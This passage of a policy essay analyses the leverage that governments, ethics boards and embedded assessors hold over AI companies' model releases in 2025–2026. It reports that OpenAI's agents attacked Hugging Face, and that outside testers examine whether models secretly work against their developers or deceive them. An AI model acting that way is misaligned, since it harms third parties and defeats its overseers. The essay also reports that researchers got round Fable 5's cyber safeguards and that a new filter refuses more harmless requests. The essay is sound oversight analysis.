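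Noah and Wu are partly discussing different cases. Noah's worst examples are demands that an agency has no power to make, while Wu mostly defends public warnings about rules that the agency could eventually adopt. The harder disagreement is over whether companies can defy a threat in practice. If they can't, Wu's main safeguard does not work. The problem is worse in fast-changing industries, where a product may be obsolete before a court rules on it.

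### Why companies seldom sue

Suppose a government regulator tells the imaginary software company to spend $5 million on extra testing, and each week of delay costs the company $2 million. A court case takes 50 weeks. Even if the company were certain to win, it would lose $100 million waiting for the ruling, so complying is far cheaper. Suing would be worthwhile only if the company expected the same demand for more than 20 products, or more than 40 if it had only an even chance of winning. A judge who finds a refusal unlawful often sends the application back to the same regulator, which may find a better reason to refuse.

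A company may also be unable to challenge a hint made in a meeting, because US courts generally review only final decisions. A company that already has its approval, like Paramount after the merger, has little reason to sue.

A company that sues will also face the same regulator again. In the NRA's case, the insurers, which needed permission from Vullo's agency to do business in New York, settled and paid, while the NRA, which the agency did not directly regulate, went to court. The Nollans had no future projects to protect, and delay hurt them less than usual because they built the house during the appeal without telling the Commission. Trade associations sometimes sue on behalf of their members so that no single company attracts the regulator's resentment.

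### Private review boards

Most of these limits bind governments, not private companies. If the software company's own board withholds consent until the company cancels an unrelated contract, the company cannot invoke *Nollan*. It has to look to the board's charter, any contract with the members, and the duties that company law imposes on directors.

Directors must generally act in good faith and in the interests of the company, or of its mission if it is a nonprofit. A director who blocked a safe product to win a personal favour would probably breach that duty. But courts are reluctant to second-guess an honest and informed decision, so a director who blocked the product out of excessive caution would probably not be found in breach. Members who are not directors may owe the company only what their contracts require. US contract law usually implies a duty of good faith. That duty may prevent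 them from using their discretion for an improper purpose, but it is much vaguer than the tests for building permits.

A company that wants a nexus rule can write one into the charter, for example by requiring the board to explain what danger it sees in a product and to demand only changes that would reduce that danger. The board would lose some bargaining power, but it might also become harder to abolish, since managers could less easily accuse it of extortion.

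## Government pressure on AI releases, 2025–2026

A private review board's charter normally lasts only as long as the company's directors want. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more protection, because in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware got the company to promise that the committee would keep its power to halt a release. They had leverage because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, though neither had a general power to review AI models.

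In 2026 the federal government intervened more directly in releases. It imposed an export rule that took two of Anthropic's models offline, and within two weeks it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed to let a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, run the business. Not For Private Gain, a group that had criticised the plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more control over the PBC than any minority shareholder.

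Either attorney general could have contested the plan in court. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California attorney general's job includes protecting charities' assets. OpenAI could not easily wait out a lawsuit because the Japanese investor SoftBank had announced that it might cut its planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

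Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control. Neither official formally objected, so a count of formal objections would leave out this concession.

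The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the final terms. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must "consider only the Mission" and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and gets "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does about safety.

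Under the clause on releases, the committee "has and will continue to have the authority" to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so managers cannot override a refusal by showing that a model passed the company's own tests.

In return, "the Attorney General shall not object to the Recapitalization", provided that OpenAI's information was complete and accurate. Jennings's office said she had secured similar commitments "as a condition to issuing her Statement of No Objection".

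This was linkage, since the officials' consent to a corporate restructuring depended on promises about who could stop a product. It would probably still pass a nexus test, because the officials were reviewing the restructuring in order to protect the nonprofit's mission. That mission includes developing AI safely, and a committee that can halt an unsafe release serves it.

OpenAI's agreement to keep its headquarters in California is harder to defend in this way. The memorandum mentions the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state. Bonta could answer that his office can supervise a charity more easily if it stays in California, but the clause would also suit any state official who wanted to keep a large employer.

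A September 2024 board decision had already given the SSC its powers, and the agreement made them harder to remove. OpenAI must tell Bonta before making any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the PBC's mission or gives up its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. OpenAI could still try to bypass the committee, but it would now risk a lawsuit from California.

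Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions and considers the result much better than the first proposal, but still thinks the restructuring conflicts with the charitable mission. It also gives reasons the SSC could turn out to be weak. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except the SSC's chair also sat on the PBC's board, and the agreement required only one more separate director within a year. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives its directors a reason to prefer speed. The 2024 document that defines the SSC's powers is not public.

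### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory the order's testing programme should be.

The White House settled on a voluntary review of AI models before release. Its order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for developers to show the government their most capable models. The head of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to include. Developers could give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government.

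The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include the Commerce Department's power over exports. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted how much new machinery it created for reviewing models.

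### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the order.

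Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On 12 June, after a series of phone calls, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. News Times (2026), republishing a Bloomberg report, says Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

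The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

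A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said that in the first call officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes but gave no details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both sides may have described the conversation honestly if Anthropic offered to fix the model but would not withdraw it first.

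Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about the danger. Sacks said the weakness could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two more weeks of checks, reported that several weaker models had matched Fable 5's results. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

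Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it named the models it had compared. Lutnick did not explain the government's concern in his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the export order. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to stop the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic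 or extreme caution about national security. If officials meant to punish the company for its views, the Supreme Court's ruling in the National Rifle Association's case might apply.

Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by calling an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

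### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed this letter and that the law did not require them to.

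Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence had some basis in public facts, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

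It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

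Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises another problem with restricting access by foreigners inside the United States. Under the rules, a company "exports" to them by releasing the technology itself, such as source code. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The government could reply that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggests they might be, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use restricted items, including software for cyberattacks. The government could also argue that a foreign laboratory could ask a model enough questions to train an imitation on the answers. According to the Harvard essay, this argument would probably fail, because the department has said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

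Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks a ban on all foreign use could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was what the two sides disputed. In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority and evidence, and asked whether officials had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

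Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled. That left a court with much less reason to decide whether he had the authority to impose them.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. Earlier that month it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove points out that investors would worry that the government could switch off the company's models whenever it liked.

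Delay also had drawbacks for the government. Rozenshtein thought a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to Sobhan, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and co-operate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments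 or circumstances changed.

Anthropic promised that before it widely releases a model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let the government test the model and its safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways to get around its safeguards, to provide computing power for government testing and research, and to help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. For Fable 5, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported weakness more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

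The export order formally covered two models, but Anthropic's promises also cover models it has not built yet. Those promises will still be useful to the government when Fable 5 is obsolete, and the threat of new controls gives Anthropic a reason to keep them. In Nunnari's bargaining model, a veto player gains most from concessions that last.

It is unclear how much of this the government gained through coercion. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it says some of the commitments continue that work. On the day of the shutdown, it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is fair, transparent and set out in law. Anthropic might have offered early testing anyway, but perhaps not on terms that let one official take its models off the market again.

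### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, and two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on 26 June. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners received access.

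OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the model's release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It describes the limited release as the best path to a broader one. Commerce Department specialists tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer their questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July.

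A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a June memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Park, in *The Federal Gate*. The official may have been legally right, since no law obliged OpenAI to ask, but the company still waited for an answer.

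The shutdown of Anthropic's models probably made the request more persuasive. Suppose OpenAI expected to lose two weeks if it agreed, and eight weeks if it refused and the government then banned the model. Considering only lost time, agreeing was better if the chance of a ban was above one in four. When OpenAI made its decision, Fable 5 had been offline for about two weeks with no announced return date, so it was reasonable to fear a long ban.

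Still, OpenAI might have agreed without that example. A source told Axios that the company had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also described GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, as its strongest model yet for cybersecurity, so it had its own reasons for caution. A delay may have hurt its business less than usual while a major rival's best models were unavailable. Postponing a public launch was also a smaller request than the government had made of Anthropic, which had to withdraw a product people were already using.

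The clearest sign of a threat came after GPT-5.6 was released. At the July hearing, a congressman questioned whether the government could make the next AI company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. This was a threat rather than a warning in Elster's terms, because Kessler's bureau controlled the consequence. His statement doesn't prove what motivated OpenAI in June, but it gives later developers good reason to expect consequences if they refuse a request.

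The GPT-5.6 episode also weakens the theory that the government was merely retaliating against Anthropic, since officials were worried about a competitor's model as well. It does not rule out the theory, because the government gave Anthropic an order but only made a request to OpenAI.

### Backdoor licensing or emergency security?

Critics can fairly call this system backdoor licensing. Companies need permission in practice, although no law requires a licence and Trump's order disclaims one. The tests are classified, so a developer cannot be sure in advance what will count as a pass. A developer that agrees to a request also has no formal decision to challenge in court.

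Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to all. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked Trump to publish the still-confidential testing framework that agencies had developed under the June order.

The security case for government pressure depends largely on speed. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone discovered a general way round Fable 5's safeguards, criminals could start using it the same day, and fixing the safeguards later would not recover stolen data. A normal regulation might take many months, so Wu's defence of agency threats in fast-changing industries fits this situation well. Officials also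 have a reason to keep some tests secret, because publishing them could help developers train a model to pass without making it safer.

If a government blocked every model with a weakness, few would remain on the market. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that nobody can yet build a useful model that is impossible to misuse, so the realistic aim is to make misuse difficult. Removing a model can also harm security. Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

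Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging such weaknesses. The draft rates each weakness by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If officials adopted something similar, a company could at least predict when they would intervene. But the government might reasonably want a say in the scale, since the companies drafting it would also be subject to it.

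The security case is a good reason to have an emergency power to pause a release while experts examine it. It is a weaker defence of what happened in June, because officials used a rule about foreigners to address a weakness that an American criminal could have exploited just as easily. If Anthropic's tests are right, officials also left other models available that could do the same things. Wu expected formal rules to replace threats eventually. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

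Anthropic's promise of early testing is closely connected to the danger that prompted the order. Its promise of computing power for joint research is less closely connected, although officials may need some of that computing power to run their tests.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 the administration announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the accord.

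The companies made four commitments but set no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House then published. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

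The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports much later. But all six companies signed the commitments after the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model off the market, so they may not want to risk missing a deadline.

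Congress could replace these arrangements with a clear legal power to block models. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three proposals, none of which has become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government stop dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

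Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which safety advocates considered weaker. Under that draft, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

These designs would give a regulator different amounts of leverage. If a company needs approval before it can release a model, each week of review costs it money, and officials could use the wait to seek unrelated concessions, as the FCC's critics say it did with Skydance. If officials must first persuade a court, the company can keep selling the model while they prepare their case. Delay then favors the company, and might be most dangerous when the threat is new and the evidence incomplete. Congress could limit the leverage that comes with required approval by giving the regulator a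 deadline and a nexus rule, which would bar demands unrelated to the review. The FDA's rush of approvals before its deadlines suggests that the time limit would need some flexibility.

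## AI company boards that can only advise

Much of the scrutiny AI companies get comes from reviewers they chose themselves, because Congress has not yet given any regulator a clear power to block AI models. Most of these reviewers can only advise. In an early guide to designing an ethics board, Schuett and colleagues cover the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, resources and decision-making, including whether its decisions are binding. They expected advice to reduce risk more if the board could speak directly to the company's directors, and if the directors took risk seriously and were able to act on it.

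By 2023, two well-known boards had failed, one at Google and the other at Axon, which makes Tasers, body cameras and software for the police.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 with academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. Members later cited this decision in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) as an example of their influence.

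Axon gave up fairly little with this concession. It was not selling a camera with face recognition, and San Francisco had banned city agencies from using the technology a month earlier. The concession was also temporary. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the original board, objected that there had been too little public debate, but he no longer had a position at the company from which to press the point.

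The board's other big case was Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Its members considered it for more than a year. In May 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a pilot study, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a report by members who later resigned. In the pilot, police would have used the drone only where it might prevent a police shooting, according to the members, quoted in AI News.

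Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week afterwards, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings and place them in schools and other likely targets. The board had never examined this use. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, compared the drones to fire sprinklers, according to The Markup (2023).

Before the announcement, the members had pleaded with Axon to pull back. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith defended going public as a way to bring the idea into a wider conversation about school safety. But the company had promised to consult the board, and the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accuses it of bypassing that commitment.

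On 6 June nine of the twelve members announced their resignation. Smith said Axon was "pausing work on this project", according to Futurism. So the company put the drone on hold within days of announcing it, although it had ignored the board's formal vote a few weeks before.

The nine resignations probably mattered, but Axon faced other pressure too. EFF (2022), a digital-rights group that opposed the drone, thanked both the board and the many people who had objected on social media. Axon had also made the plan unusually conspicuous by announcing it so soon after a massacre. If it had quietly started the small pilot instead, the resignations might have attracted much less attention.

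The members who resigned could not do so again. Only three members were left, and Axon could choose whom to consult next. Suppose the imaginary software company expects to earn $15 million from a product, but its board's resignation would cost it $20 million in lost customers, so it shelves the product. A year later the critics have left the board, and launching the product would cost only $2 million in bad publicity, so the company has good reason to try again. A company that expects this will prefer to announce a pause rather than a cancellation.

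*ION Takeaways*, which the former members published, describes Axon as still pursuing weaponised drones at the time, and The Markup reported in September 2023 that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. In late 2022 Axon had announced a new body, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. According to Schuett and colleagues, it comments on only some of Axon's products, from the standpoint of ethics and racial equity. That remit is narrower than the old board's and leaves Axon more room to decide which products the council sees.

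The two Axon decisions support what Schuett and colleagues expected about willing directors. The board had the same formal power both times, but it got its way in 2019, when the company had little to lose by agreeing, and not in 2022, when the chief executive believed in the product. The resignations may have helped other companies' boards more than Axon's own, since members of those boards can now point to Axon when they threaten to leave.

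### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on problems such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

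In this case the employees had the leverage, though they had no formal say over the council either. Google could have kept James and angered its staff, or removed her and angered conservatives. Abolishing the council was easier than either, because no outside group depended on it, it had no past decisions to defend, and it had no charter or separate funding that would have made it awkward to close.

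Schuett and colleagues treat the choice of members as one of the main design questions, and attribute the council's troubles to the people Google picked. Different members might well have avoided the petition, but Google could still have closed the council with a blog post the first time they gave unwelcome advice.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board much more protection. The board began hearing cases in 2020, and Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust. The board reviews the company's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta must carry out its rulings unless that would break the law. The board's recommendations on wider policy are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

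A binding ruling on one case can pressure a company to change the policy behind it. In May 2021 Facebook's Oversight Board upheld the company's suspension of Donald Trump, but found that Facebook's rules did not allow an indefinite suspension and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook settled on two years and published new rules for public figures who break its policies during unrest.

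The board reported in December 2025 that, by its own count, Meta had implemented 75 per cent of the board's more than 300 recommendations. Like the FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisers, that figure includes things the company might have done anyway. The recommendations also vary greatly in how much Meta would have to change. Telling users which rule their post broke is useful, but it is a much smaller concession than giving up a policy the company cares about.

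In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Meta did not refer either change to the Oversight Board first, and the board's charter did not require it to. In April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not saying whether it had assessed the effect on human rights. The board asked for such an assessment but could not restore the old rules.

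The change also affected the board's power to make binding rulings. The board judges posts partly by Meta's own rules, so when Meta permits more, the board has less reason to order a post's removal. This let Meta bypass the board without defying any of its rulings.

Later in 2025 Meta did ask the board which countries to leave out when it extended Community Notes abroad. This system of user-written corrections had already replaced fact-checkers in the United States. The board could influence the details of the policy, but Meta had already chosen its main direction. None of this would lower the 75 per cent figure, which counts recommendations adopted and leaves out decisions on which Meta never sought advice.

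Schuett and colleagues expected an ethics board's interpretations of company principles to have more effect if the interpretations were binding. The experience of Meta's board with individual posts supports this, but a binding interpretation has less effect when the company can rewrite the text being interpreted.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has recently tried a different arrangement, in which outside organisations send staff to work inside the company. In the summer of 2026, news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shook the AI field. Anthropic then pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access".

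Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) set much the same standard later that month. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued that outsiders who test only the finished model do so too late, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. That argument qualifies the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who called the decision to release a model one of the most important points to intervene, though they recognised that some risks come from sources other than a model's release, such as published research.

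OpenAI was meanwhile setting out its own terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted assessors to follow seven principles, one of which was to allow time to fix problems before publishing them. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
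|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | How models change inside during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Sets its own priorities within that run |
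| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, public findings on released models only |

All four assessors get access that outsiders rarely have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering unfinished models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessor needs. But OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope in advance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

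Transluce has published the most detailed terms. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce asks for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Transluce first raises any dispute with its contact at OpenAI and can then take it to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can also approach the committee directly. There is no outside arbitrator, so OpenAI or its nonprofit makes the final decision. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce cannot stop a release itself, but it has a direct route to people who can, much as Schuett and colleagues recommended.

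The public will see less than the reviewers do. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other confidential information from its report. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

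In return, the assessors get the right to describe these restrictions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. A refusal therefore causes OpenAI some embarrassment, which gives the assessors a little leverage over a company that is otherwise free to say no. This leverage may weaken if every report lists many refusals and readers stop noticing them.

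METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain which of them rested on missing evidence, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Even so, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation.

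### The critics' objections

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object to the gap between Altman's promise and the agreements. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff are important because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed.

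If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Schuett and colleagues had suggested that an ethics board could protect whistleblowers by giving them a trusted contact, but an assessor that must involve the company first cannot protect them this way.

Employees may also be nervous about talking. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. Their letter gives one side of a dispute about their own jobs, but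 a wide right of access is of little use if staff stop answering questions. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who welcomed the choice of assessors, agreed with the critics that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

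He was more doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looked to him like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since it might receive another offer.

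The other assessors have a milder version of the same problem. Transluce hopes to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI has not yet agreed to the details. In the repeated-bargaining model, a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient now. OpenAI also has some reason for restraint, because an assessment will not persuade people if the assessor says it could not do the work.

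Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

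Apollo could quit, as Axon's board did. That would embarrass OpenAI shortly before the accord's first deadline on 31 December, but OpenAI would still have three other assessors. Apollo would also lose whatever it could learn in the rest of its four months.

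## AI company boards that can block a release

If Apollo withdrew from an evaluation, OpenAI could still release the model. OpenAI's directors have much more power, since they can stop a release or dismiss the managers who want it. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, and within five days it agreed to take him back.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI's whole business. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no board seat, although it had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November four directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff and the public almost no details.

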